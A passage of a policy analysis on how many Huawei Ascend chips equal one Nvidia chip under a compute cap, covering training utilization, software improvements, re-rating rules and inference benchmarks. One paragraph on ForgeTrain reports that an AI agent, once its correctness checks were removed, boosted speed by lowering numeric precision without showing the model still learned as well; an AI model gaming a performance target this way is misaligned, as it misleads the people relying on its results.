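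Part of this gap comes from the H100's faster 8-bit arithmetic, which CANN cannot provide on a chip that lacks it. Measuring the H100's utilization against its 8-bit peak would double the ratio of Ascend to H100 utilization and halve the ratio of their peaks, so the delivered ratio would stay at about 0.18 H100s per Ascend chip.

Ascend utilization looks better when compared with Beam. Sun and colleagues' 505-billion-parameter model is almost the same size as Beam, and its operations per token correspond to about 20 billion active parameters, against Beam's 23.4 billion. Its MFU is 0.91 times Beam's. However, the Ascend figure covers only 21 training steps on 384 chips, which took less than three minutes, while Beam's comes from a three-week run on 16 times as many chips. For Pangu Ultra MoE, the simple rule gives a ratio to Beam of 0.68 to 0.97.

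In Sun and colleagues' MoE run, the chips spent 31% of each step waiting for communication, mostly for tokens being sent to and from experts. The links between chips have been a weak point for Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Nvidia's NVLink is more than ten times as fast as the standard PCIe 4.0 connection used with the 910C, although Huawei has since developed a faster link of its own. Better kernels would not close this part of the utilization gap, because it comes from hardware.

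Who measured the throughput also matters. Nvidia's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 TFLOPS per chip on GB300 systems, which contain B300 chips, while Beam's developers reached about 470 on their GB300 systems. Nvidia's figure is 2.6 times as high, and its use of 8-bit arithmetic could explain a factor of up to two. Huawei employees wrote or co-wrote all the Ascend reports in the table, but only one of the Nvidia figures comes from Nvidia. Comparing Huawei's results with those of Nvidia's customers therefore probably overstates the Ascend's relative throughput.

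### The failed R2 run and what followed

DeepSeek's experience in 2025 was much worse than Huawei's reports suggest. After the company released its R1 model in January, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times report based on three people familiar with the matter, describes persistent technical problems when DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend. The company switched to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The problems were the main reason R2's release was delayed.

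The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, also citing the Financial Times, adds that the team could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), some analysts at the time considered Ascend chips unstable and their connections slow. None of these accounts gives the number of chips or the throughput before the failures. The story relies on anonymous sources, but it makes it hard to believe that every competent laboratory could have reached 52% on Ascend in 2025.

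China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had more success. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's MoE models, which have 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. China Telecom trained the largest on 8,192 Ascend devices with Huawei's help, and the paper describes the MFU as high.

Throughput can easily change without any change to the chip or the model. In one training run, the firmware saved power by lowering an Ascend chip's clock speed when its operations were very short. An MoE model performs many short operations as it sends tokens to experts and collects the results, so the chips slowed down in the middle of training. Changing one firmware threshold raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 devices. An owner could restore the old threshold before an inspection to lower the measured throughput.

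In November 2026 China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, an MoE model with 285 billion parameters. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs without any Nvidia hardware. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* reports that the company's researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the 910C.

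Other laboratories have moved parts of their training to Chinese chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had handled the post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from most of its data. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that a growing number of laboratories were also trying Chinese chips for earlier phases. But *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

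DeepSeek apparently intends to try training on Ascend again, this time with V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper, which relied on industry sources. If the run succeeds and DeepSeek publishes its throughput, that would be the most useful training figure yet for Ascend, because DeepSeek doesn't sell chips and has trained similar models on Nvidia hardware.

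### Runs without an MFU

R2 does not appear in any table of utilization figures, because a failed run has no MFU to publish. The published figures therefore come from runs that worked, and mostly from developers who were satisfied with the result. Nvidia's customers have failed runs too, so the utilization ratio is biased only to the extent that one family's runs fail more often or take up more training time when they fail. Suppose that failed runs took up a quarter of all training time on Ascend clusters and none on Nvidia clusters. A published utilization ratio of 0.8 would then correspond to a ratio of 0.6 in useful work. Nobody has published the failure rates needed to correct the ratio.

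An agreement should probably not permanently discount Ascend chips for such failures. The failures depend heavily on experience, and China Telecom had trained a large model entirely on 910Cs within 16 months of the report on R2. A ratio set as if the failures of 2025 were inherent to the chip would soon have let China keep too many Ascend chips.

### What ratio the figures support

For a party that distrusts Huawei, the reports are most useful as a minimum for the utilization that Ascend chips can reach. Huawei published them when high utilization helped it sell chips. If they are accurate, its engineers can reach at least these levels, and China could not easily argue in a negotiation that Ascend chips manage only 25% on dense models. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei has released the code it used to train a later model,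 so outsiders can check some of the work, although repeating a full run would take a large Ascend cluster.

The reports are much weaker evidence for an exact ratio. They cover different models and numbers of chips, and the developers had no common method for counting operations or choosing a peak. With 16-bit peaks, the large runs support a utilization ratio of roughly 0.9 to 1.05 for dense models and 0.45 to 0.95 for MoE models. The MoE range matters more for a cap because most of the largest recent models in these reports use MoE.

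Many of these results come from the 910B, but its successor, the 910C, has similar dies. A 910C has 0.79 times the peak performance of an H100, so utilization ratios from 0.45 to 1.05 mean it delivers 0.36 to 0.83 times the throughput. A cap of one million H100-equivalents, measured by delivered throughput, would then allow between 1.2 million and 2.8 million 910Cs.

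## Repeated measurements: how new software changes the ratio between the same chips

A utilization ratio can go out of date without any change to the chips, because developers keep improving the software on both sides. The new ratio depends on how much faster each side's chips have become:

new utilization ratio = old utilization ratio × (Ascend speedup / Nvidia speedup)

If software raises Ascend throughput by 30% and Nvidia throughput by 10%, an Ascend-to-Nvidia ratio of 0.75 rises to 0.89. Repeated measurements of Ascend alone therefore show how fast its software is improving, but not how fast the ratio is changing.

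### Tripling the MFU of the Ascend 910C

In 2026, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research organization, nearly tripled the speed at which its Ascend 910Cs post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that the chips reached an MFU of 11.67% with an open-source training recipe. The engineers then changed how they divided the model among the chips, coordinated the chips better with the servers' CPUs, and rewrote many kernels. These changes raised MFU to 34.22%, 2.93 times the starting value. The paper came out in July, about three months after the model.

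A change of this size would greatly alter an equivalence ratio. Nvidia's engineers reached 37% on H100s with DeepSeek-V3, an earlier and simpler model. If an H100 also reached 37% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 910C would have equaled 0.25 H100s with the first recipe and 0.73 with the last.

Communication took 40.8 seconds of each training step, or 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Almost half of that time went to combining partial results from devices that shared a layer or trained copies of the model on different data, and 37% went to passing results between successive groups of layers. Sending tokens to experts took only 14.5%, because the chips were in a Huawei system with very fast links. To reduce the other communication, the engineers split each attention layer across two devices instead of four and kept every expert whole. They also gave each device several small groups of layers,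 as Huawei had done for Pangu Ultra.

Coordinating with the CPUs helped mainly by freeing memory. Each device has 64 gigabytes, and training must store several extra numbers for every parameter to update it. The engineers moved these numbers to the servers' main memory and fetched each portion while the chip was updating the previous one. The freed memory allowed larger batches and less recomputation.

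The kernel work had two parts. In the first, the engineers merged long chains of small operations. One training step started 206,503 kernels, many of which only copied numbers or changed their format. In one part of the model, the program converted 16-bit numbers to 32 bits too early, which doubled the data that later kernels had to fetch. Rewriting seven such groups of operations cut their total time from 10.2 to 3.5 seconds per step without changing the mathematics.

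For the second part, the institute built AuraKernel, an AI agent that tunes kernels. It first calculates a promising way to cut the data into blocks. Then a language model edits the code, and a test system compiles it, checks the results and times it on a real Ascend chip. The agent keeps a change only if the kernel becomes at least 2% faster, since smaller differences could be measurement noise. It returns to an earlier version when an approach fails, and stores successful changes for use on other kernels.

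AuraKernel's best result was an 11.9-fold speedup of a simple normalization kernel, and its average speedup across 14 kernels of this kind was 2.06-fold. The most computationally demanding kernel, which computes the parameter updates for DeepSeek's sparse attention, sped up by at most 1.24-fold. Sparse attention uses only a selected part of the text for each token. This part is almost the same for neighboring tokens, but the original kernel fetched it again for each one. AuraKernel changed the kernel to handle several tokens at once.

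Together, the merged operations and AuraKernel's improvements to the sparse-attention kernels saved about 8 of the roughly 40 seconds of computation per step. Even if the step had involved no communication, that saving would have raised MFU by only a quarter. Most of the 2.93-fold gain must therefore have come from less communication, less waiting and better use of memory.

The low starting point also makes the gain look more dramatic than it was. The 11.67% came from a public recipe for a new model with unusual parts. The institute's 34.22% is only slightly above the 30% that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, although the two figures may be based on different ways of counting operations. Much of the gain was performance recovered by adapting Ascend software to a new model, and an Nvidia chip has a similar loss to recover.

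### The same model on H100 and Ascend

*ForgeTrain* measured Ascend and Nvidia chips before and after a software improvement. Its developers, from Tsinghua University, two other universities and the company ModelBest, had AI agents write a new training program for each combination of model and chip. General-purpose training software is slower because it has to support many models and machines. A program written for one combination can leave out the unused parts and merge steps that the general software keeps separate.

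The agents first had to reproduce the results of existing software bit for bit. They could then change the order of calculations as long as the model learned equally well, but they could not edit the tests. When the developers removed these checks in one trial, the agent gained speed by storing some numbers at lower precision, without showing that the model still learned as well. A party to an agreement could gain throughput in the same way if nobody checked how well the model had learned.

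One of the models, with 1 billion parameters, ran on both H100s and Ascend 910s:

| Software | H100 MFU | Ascend 910 MFU | Utilization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (Megatron-LM on H100, MindSpeed on Ascend) | 48.5% | 40.2% | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 50.8% | 46.4% | 0.91 |
| Gain | 4.7% | 15.5% | 10% |

The Ascend program improved more than three times as much as the H100 program, but the ratio rose by only 10% because the H100 also became faster. The agents overtook the existing software after three to five rounds of accepted changes on Ascend, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on H100s, which suggests that Huawei's software had more easy improvements left.

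The final ratio of 0.91 is more reliable than the initial 0.83. *ForgeTrain* counts operations exactly, but its developers could not confirm that MindSpeed's own speed log uses the same count. An error in that log would change the 40.2%, and therefore the size of the improvement, but not the 46.4%. MindSpeed was also built on Megatron version 0.12.1, while the H100s ran version 0.15, so part of the initial gap may come from the older version.

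All the figures in the table are for two devices. On 32 Ascend devices, MindSpeed fell to 33.6% and an AI-written program reached 37.0%. An older AI model wrote the program for the larger test, so the drop from 46.4% to 37.0% is not purely an effect of scale. MindSpeed's drop, from 40.2% to 33.6%, better shows the effect of adding devices. Without a matching test on 32 H100s, the ratio at that size is unknown. Clusters under a cap would be far larger, with thousands of chips.

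The Ascend tests used CANN 8.5.0. Two months before *ForgeTrain* appeared, Gao and colleagues already recommended version 9.0.0 or later for their own kernel benchmark. The H100 software was not the newest either, so these tests don't show whether the current ratio is above or below 0.91.

### Gains on Nvidia and AMD chips

Throughput on Nvidia's chips can also rise several-fold while a model is new. DeepSeek-V4 needed new kernels on every kind of chip. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang, reports that the program could run the model on Nvidia, AMD and NPU hardware (the category that includes Ascend) from the day the model was released. But the first version was slow. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that throughput per Nvidia chip rose from about 2,200 tokens per second in April 2026 to about 11,200 in June, on the same type of hardware and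 with each user receiving text at roughly the same speed.

AMD started from a much lower point. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* found that throughput per chip on AMD's MI355X rose 110.5-fold in 26 days, so the first version must have been almost unusable. Many of the changes merged small operations into larger kernels, as the Shenzhen engineers did on Ascend.

| Chip | Work | Improvement | Period |
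|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 110.5 times | 26 days |
| Nvidia GB300 | Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.1 times | about 2 months |
| Ascend 910C | Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.93 times | at most about 3 months |
| Ascend 910 | Training a 1B model | 1.15 times | |
| Nvidia H100 | Training a 1B model | 1.05 times | |

The large gains all come from a new model in its first months, while the small ones come from a conventional model that already had good software. Dividing one row by another does not give a ratio between the chips, because training and running a model use a chip differently. But the rows do show that the test date matters most when the model is new. If one party tested DeepSeek-V4 in April and the other in June, the difference in dates alone could change the ratio severalfold.

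An agreement could avoid most of these changes in the ratio by choosing a reference workload that has been public for a year or more. But the ratio would then reflect performance on older models, and a party's most valuable work would probably be on newer ones.

### Whether the utilization ratio will approach 1

Nvidia's software is closer to its limits on established models, so Ascend has more room to improve. In *ForgeTrain*'s test, the H100 gained only 5%. If the same pattern held every year, Ascend's utilization would catch up within about a year. The ratio could then rise above 1, because in the controlled tests Ascend chips already reached a higher share of their peak than the H100 did on large matrix multiplications.

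AI agents could speed this up by replacing scarce engineers. Few programmers know how to write Ascend kernels, while Nvidia has a large developer community. *ForgeTrain*'s agents took about ten hours to write an H100 program that overtook Megatron-LM, and another two to three days to reach the program's final speed. If Ascend developers can get similar results in days, the small number of CANN experts will matter much less.

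*AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark from the same Shenzhen team, reports less encouraging results. It tested how much AI agents could speed up 17 existing Ascend kernels. About 70% of the combinations of model and agent software averaged a speedup below 1.2 times. Results depended heavily on the agent software. GPT-5.6 averaged 1.69 times with one program and 1.05 with another. Claude Opus 5, using Anthropic's agent software, sped up every kernel and more than doubled the speed of seven.

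These 17 kernels are the easiest third of the benchmark, and the team has not yet published results for complex attention kernels. But stronger AI models than the ones it tested are already available. The low average is therefore weak evidence of how well agents will perform in a year.

AI agents also work on Nvidia's kernels, where the agents have an advantage. *SLAI T-Rex* explains that language models have learned from a lot of public CUDA code, while Ascend's programming language is uncommon and requires separate code for the chip and the host computer. One of *ForgeTrain*'s agents wrote an H100 attention kernel that was 5.6% faster than FlashAttention-4, one of the best kernels written by people. If agents raise throughput equally on both chip families, the ratio between them will not change.

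Support from DeepSeek may help Ascend more directly. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis covered DeepSeek's support for Ascend and an Ascend version of TileLang, a language for writing kernels. SGLang already uses TileLang kernels for DeepSeek-V4, so developers could in principle write a kernel once and adapt it to both Ascend and Nvidia chips. Chinese laboratories would then get working kernels for new models sooner.

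A kernel that works may still be slow. The Shenzhen engineers took four existing kernels written in Triton, another general kernel language, and rewrote them in Huawei's own language. The new versions were between 1.9 and 7.6 times as fast. Some of the gain came from better choices of block size or number format, which the engineers might also have made in Triton. Even so, kernels written in a shared language will probably still need specialists or AI agents to close the last part of the speed gap.

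New model designs can widen the gap between Ascend and Nvidia again. In the Shenzhen profile, the matrix units were busy more than 90% of the time during the main multiplications, which Huawei had tuned for years. The new sparse-attention kernels took up about a quarter of computation time and left the arithmetic units mostly idle. Every design with new operations needs newly tuned kernels, and Nvidia's larger community usually has good ones first. But SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* explains that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with inference on Ascend in mind. If Chinese laboratories do this more often, new designs could favor Ascend.

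New chips also make some earlier work obsolete. *ForgeTrain*'s Ascend kernels use block sizes chosen to exactly fill the 910's on-chip memory, so they would need to be revised for a chip with a different layout. Most of the measured gains above come from the 910 series, but Epoch AI describes the Ascend 950 as Huawei's flagship for 2026. Nvidia has the same problem with each generation, but its customers find faults and publish fixes quickly, as the two months of work on the GB300 show.

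The ratio probably rises slowly on established models and drops sharply when a new model or chip appears. The size of the drops is hard to estimate because nobody has published matched tests of both chip families starting from the day a model is released.

### Fixed ratios, re-rating and automatic increases

An agreement that used delivered throughput would need a rule for this drift. The simplest rule is to measure the ratio once and keep it. Each side could then use all the throughput it gained from better software, which would give both a strong reason to improve it. China would probably gain more, because Ascend has more room for improvement. With *ForgeTrain*'s figures, a ratio fixed at 0.83 would undercount Ascend chips by 9% once the true ratio reached 0.91. A fixed ratio also rewards a party for postponing software work until after signing.

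The second remedy is re-rating, in which the parties repeat the test every year or two and change the ratio. This keeps the ratio closer to the truth, but it has an odd effect on incentives. Suppose the cap is in units of a current H100, and China fills it with Ascend chips:

total Ascend throughput = (cap / delivered ratio) × throughput per Ascend chip = cap × throughput per H100

The throughput of an Ascend chip cancels out. Better Ascend software would raise the ratio, and China would have to switch off chips until its total returned to its previous level. China would save electricity and hardware but could not do more work, except in the months before the next test. If American engineers improved Nvidia's software, the H100's throughput would rise, and so would the total that both China and the United States could have.

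The parties could prevent this by defining the unit as the H100's throughput on the day of signature. Both sides would then have to switch off chips as their software improved. That would hold total computing power steady, which may be the purpose of the cap, but it would penalize all software improvements equally. Under either definition, a party would have a reason to run old software during the test.

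How often to re-rate depends on the workload. An annual test would probably miss a change of about 10% for an established model, but throughput on a new model could triple between tests. If tests were very frequent, the parties would start arguing over random variation. They could borrow AuraKernel's rule and ignore changes below a set size, although a 2% threshold would be too strict for a test on thousands of chips.

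Gao and colleagues use a calculated hardware limit to score kernels in their benchmark because it stays the same across software releases. They point out that an unchanged kernel could be twice as fast as one release of Huawei's software and only 1.4 times as fast as the next. They also store the measured baselines with the benchmark so that they can update them. A treaty would similarly have to record the software version behind every ratio of delivered throughput.

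A third remedy is to test the chips only once, start the ratio at the measured value, and raise it on agreed dates until it equals the ratio of peak specifications. The table shows a four-year schedule for the 910C, starting from the utilization ratio of 0.75 assumed earlier.

| Years after signature | Utilization ratio | H100-equivalents per 910C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
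| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

China could not slow the scheduled increase by hiding its progress, because later measurements would not affect it. China would keep the extra throughput if its software improved faster than the schedule, but its chips would be counted as delivering more than they did if the software improved more slowly. This would give China a strong incentive to improve CANN, and neither side would have to inspect running software after the first test.

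The schedule's weakness is that it is a forecast. Four years would be too long with *ForgeTrain*'s ratio of 0.91, but the drops caused by new models could make it too short. Errors would shrink over time only if utilization on the two chip families converged. China would also have a strong reason to show a low value in the first test, since that would lower the ratio for all four years.

The parties would also have to decide how to treat new chips. If every new model started at 0.75, Huawei could renew the discount by releasing a slightly different version, and it already sells several versions under one name. A single schedule for all chips would prevent this, because a chip introduced in the third year would start at 0.94. Huawei would then have to get its software ready before the launch or accept that its newest chips would be rated above the performance they could yet deliver.

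## Inference measurements: why one chip needs more than one ratio

Inference, the running of a finished model, uses a chip differently than training does. An Ascend 950DT should do about half the work of an H100 at one stage of inference and about 20% more than an H100 at another. Neither training results nor a single inference test is therefore enough to set the equivalence ratio.

### Prefill and decode

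A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them together and use each parameter it fetches from memory many times. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. The chip also saves some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

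In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. At every step the chip reads the parameters and the request's KV cache from memory, so speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

Large operators often run the two stages on separate machines. According to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, DeepSeek uses ordinary eight-chip servers for prefill and systems of 64 to 128 chips for decode. Huawei likewise has one version of the Ascend 950 for prefill and another for decode.

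### Two ratios from one set of specifications

The table compares both versions with the H100, using Huawei's rounded FP8 peak and the bandwidth figures from Epoch AI.

| | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak (TFLOPS) | 1,979 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| H100-equivalents by arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| H100-equivalents by bandwidth | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.48 |

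The 950PR is worth about half an H100 by either measure, but the 950DT's bandwidth ratio is 2.3 times its arithmetic ratio.

Most services do both kinds of work. If an H100 spends a share p of its time on prefill and the rest on decode, the ratio for the whole workload is:

1 / overall ratio = p / prefill ratio + (1 − p) / decode ratio

For the 950DT, this gives 0.89 if prefill takes a quarter of the H100's time, 0.71 if it takes half, and 0.60 if it takes three-quarters.

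The formula assumes that each chip does both stages. An owner of both kinds of chip can get more throughput by giving each chip one stage. Suppose an H100 needs half an hour of prefill and half an hour of decode to complete a set of requests. If an H100 and a 950DT each did both stages, they would complete a total of 1.71 sets per hour. If the H100 did only prefill and the 950DT only decode, they would complete 2 sets per hour, ignoring the time needed to move KV caches between them. The 950DT would then add as much throughput as a second H100. Its value therefore depends partly on which other chips the owner has.

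### Batch size

The ratio also changes within decode, because the requests in a batch share each fetch of the parameters. With 8-bit parameters, each request adds two operations per byte fetched, so a batch of 100 requests allows 200 operations per byte. The table applies the roofline limit to a dense model.

| Requests at once | Operations per byte | H100 limit (TFLOPS) | 950DT limit (TFLOPS) | Ratio |
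|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 | 8 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 200 | 670 | 800 | 1.19 |
| 150 | 300 | 1,005 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 400 | 1,340 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 600 | 1,979 | 1,000 | 0.51 |

Doubling the batch from 150 to 300 halves the ratio, because the 950DT's arithmetic capacity is already fully used at 150 while the H100's is not. The calculation leaves out the KV caches. Each request has its own, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per request, and long conversations can keep decode limited by memory bandwidth even at large batch sizes.

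### The 910C and the H100 on DeepSeek-R1

The Ascend 910C is often said to deliver 60% of the H100's inference performance. The best-known source is a Tom's Hardware headline, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% Nvidia H100 inference performance*, which gives no model, batch size or response time. The figure is below the 910C's ratio to the H100 in both peak arithmetic (0.79) and bandwidth (0.96), so it would imply that the 910C has lower utilization. Without the test settings, nobody can repeat the test or tell which stage of inference it measured, so the figure deserves almost no weight in negotiations.

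*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* does give its test settings. Engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers, served DeepSeek-R1 on 256 Ascend 910Cs, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They converted the 671-billion-parameter MoE model to 8-bit integers because the 910C has no FP8 mode. The converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

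The engineers compared their throughput with published figures for the H100 and the H800, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. All figures are in tokens per second per chip.

| Stage | Nvidia result | Nvidia | Ascend 910C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 5,655 | 0.90 |
| Prefill | H100 with SGLang, ideal balance | 7,417 | 6,688 | 0.90 |
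| Prefill | H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 6,688 | 0.85 |
| Prefill | H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 5,655 | 1.40 |
| Decode | H100 with SGLang | 2,172 | 1,943 | 0.89 |
| Decode | H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 2,325 | 1,943 | 0.84 |
| Decode | H800, DeepSeek's blog | 1,850 | 1,943 | 1.05 |

The measured throughput is 5,655 tokens per second. The 6,688 that Huawei highlights is a projection that assumes every expert gets an equal share of the work.

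The 910C delivers about 0.9 times the H100's throughput in both prefill and decode. For decode, that is close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths, 0.96. For prefill, it is better than the specifications suggest. The paper's efficiency figures imply that the 910C's 8-bit peak is about 1,500 TFLOPS, or 0.76 times the H100's, so its utilization would be 1.18 times the H100's.

These ratios probably overstate the Ascend's relative performance. Huawei's engineers tuned their own system but took the Nvidia figures from other people's reports. Choosing a different Nvidia report moves the prefill ratio from 0.85 to 1.40. The paper also dates from June 2025, and SGLang has since improved a great deal on newer models.

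The difference in latency has the opposite effect on the ratio. The H100 took about 55.6 milliseconds per output token with 128 requests per chip, while the 910C met a 50-millisecond target with 96. To meet the same target, the H100 would have to serve fewer requests at once, which would raise the decode ratio a little above 0.89.

Both decode results also depend on an assumed acceptance rate. The system drafts one extra token at each step and keeps it if the main model accepts it, which both teams assumed happens 70% of the time. The rate could differ for other text. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes how Huawei's CANN team has since avoided this problem. The team publishes the time per decode step and leaves users to adjust for the average number of tokens each step yields on their own text. With one drafted token and a 70% acceptance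 rate, that average is 1.7.

### Latency targets

A service can raise throughput by making users wait longer. Huawei tested the 910C with prompts of 4,096 tokens at three limits on the time per output token:

| Limit | Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 538 |

The same chip delivers 3.6 times as much throughput with a 50-millisecond limit as with a 15-millisecond limit. Throughput also depends on text length. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the KV caches were smaller, so the chip could hold 128 requests, and throughput at the 50-millisecond limit rose to 2,733.

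There are no matching H100 figures for the 30 and 15 millisecond latency limits, so their effect on the ratio is uncertain. Smaller batches should move the ratio toward the bandwidth ratio, which favors Ascend. Smaller batches also leave less time to hide the delays of starting kernels and exchanging messages, and this favors whichever side has the better software and links. A reference workload would need a fixed latency limit, as MLPerf's interactive tests have.

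It would also need a rule for counting reused text. Many requests repeat an earlier conversation, and the service can load the saved KV cache instead of processing that text again. In DeepSeek's live service on the 950DT, 97.2% of input tokens came from such a cache. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a prefill throughput of 26,030 tokens per second per chip without the cached tokens and 929,600 with them, a 36-fold difference due only to the counting method.

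### Chips per system

With MoE models, throughput per chip also depends on how many chips work together. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer. Huawei's 160 decode chips, with 96 requests each, handled 15,360 requests at once, so an average expert received about 480 tokens per step. If only eight chips shared the model at the same load per chip, an average expert would receive 24 tokens. The larger system therefore does 20 times as much arithmetic for every expert parameter it fetches.

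This works only if the chips can exchange tokens quickly. In a test with 256 participants, Huawei's system took 152 microseconds to send tokens to their experts and 149 to collect the results. An H800 cluster took 194 microseconds to send and 360 to collect. Part of the 910C's good performance on DeepSeek-R1 comes from this network, which an owner of eight standalone 910Cs would not have.

Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72 chips with fast links. Shan and colleagues measured up to five times as much throughput per chip on one such rack, the GB200 NVL72, as in a B200 run, although the two systems use essentially the same chip. The gain was largest when each user received text slowly. A ratio of delivered throughput between an Ascend and an Nvidia chip therefore compares two systems, and a treaty would have to name both.

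### How many Ascends match one B300

Estimates for newer chips equate three or four Ascend 950s with one Nvidia Blackwell chip, such as the B200 or B300. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 Blackwells. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tests that claim by modeling both systems rather than measuring them. It estimates that a B300 in a GB300 system has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT, but eight to ten times its training throughput. The training estimate starts from the 30% utilization that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE and subtracts time for failures and communication.

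DeepSeek published live figures in December 2026, when it released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The figures cover a two-hour period on December 1 (Faisal, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, 2026). Each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan per hour at off-peak prices, and an unnamed competing chip earned 318.1. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, suspects that the competitor is a B200 or GB200.

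Revenue is only a rough substitute for throughput. New input, cached input and output have different prices, so two chips with equal revenue may do different amounts of work. But 赵 also compares DeepSeek's attention kernels, and they give a similar ratio. They reach 1,350 TFLOPS in prefill and 1,024 in decode on a B200, against 425 and 372 on an Ascend 950.

| Basis | Ascends per Nvidia chip |
|---|---|
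| Memory bandwidth, 950DT and B300 | 2.0 |
| Live revenue, 950DT and unnamed chip | 2.7 |
| Attention kernel in decode, Ascend 950 and B200 | 2.8 |
| Cunningham's inference model, 950DT and B300 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Attention kernel in prefill, Ascend 950 and B200 | 3.2 |
| Liang's reported planning ratio | 4 |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, 950DT and B300 | 6.8 |
| Cunningham's training model, 950DT and B300 | 8–10 |

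The Ascend kernels have little room to improve. DeepSeek puts them at 98.5% of the hardware's arithmetic limit in prefill and 86.1% in decode. Both percentages imply a limit of about 432 TFLOPS, which matches the throughput of the matrix units in the 32-core Ascend 950. The B200's 1,350 TFLOPS is about 60% of its 16-bit peak, so further tuning may help Nvidia's chip more.

Converting the inference estimates into H100s requires assuming how many H100s a B300 is worth. If it is worth 2.3 to 2.4, as its 16-bit peak and bandwidth suggest, then a 950DT is worth about 0.7 to 0.8 H100s in Cunningham's model, which is between the 950DT's arithmetic and bandwidth ratios. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic could make it worth more than 2.4 H100s, which would raise the 950DT's value too.

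Sellers can choose the comparison that suits them. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that a 950PR has 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with low arithmetic throughput (about 296 TFLOPS in FP8) but 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The 950PR has 3.4 times the H20's arithmetic throughput and 0.4 times its bandwidth. Huawei's figure is therefore plausible for prefill, but the H20 should be 2.5 times as fast at decode when bandwidth is the limit.

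### Tests by outsiders

InferenceX, an open benchmark from SemiAnalysis, could provide a more neutral comparison. It runs the same models on different chips and plots each chip's throughput against the speed at which each user receives text. The comparisons listed on SemiAnalysis's public pages are between Nvidia and AMD chips. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues already had Ascend results for DeepSeek-V4 and planned to compare them with the H200 and B200 in the same test program. Shan and Patel followed in October with low-level tests of a 28-core 950PR. As of early December, SemiAnalysis does not appear to have published the side-by-side inference results.

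*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a deployment without a large company's engineers. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, used a single system of 16 Ascend 910s to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded answers from 20 other language models, and a version of that model that could also read images.

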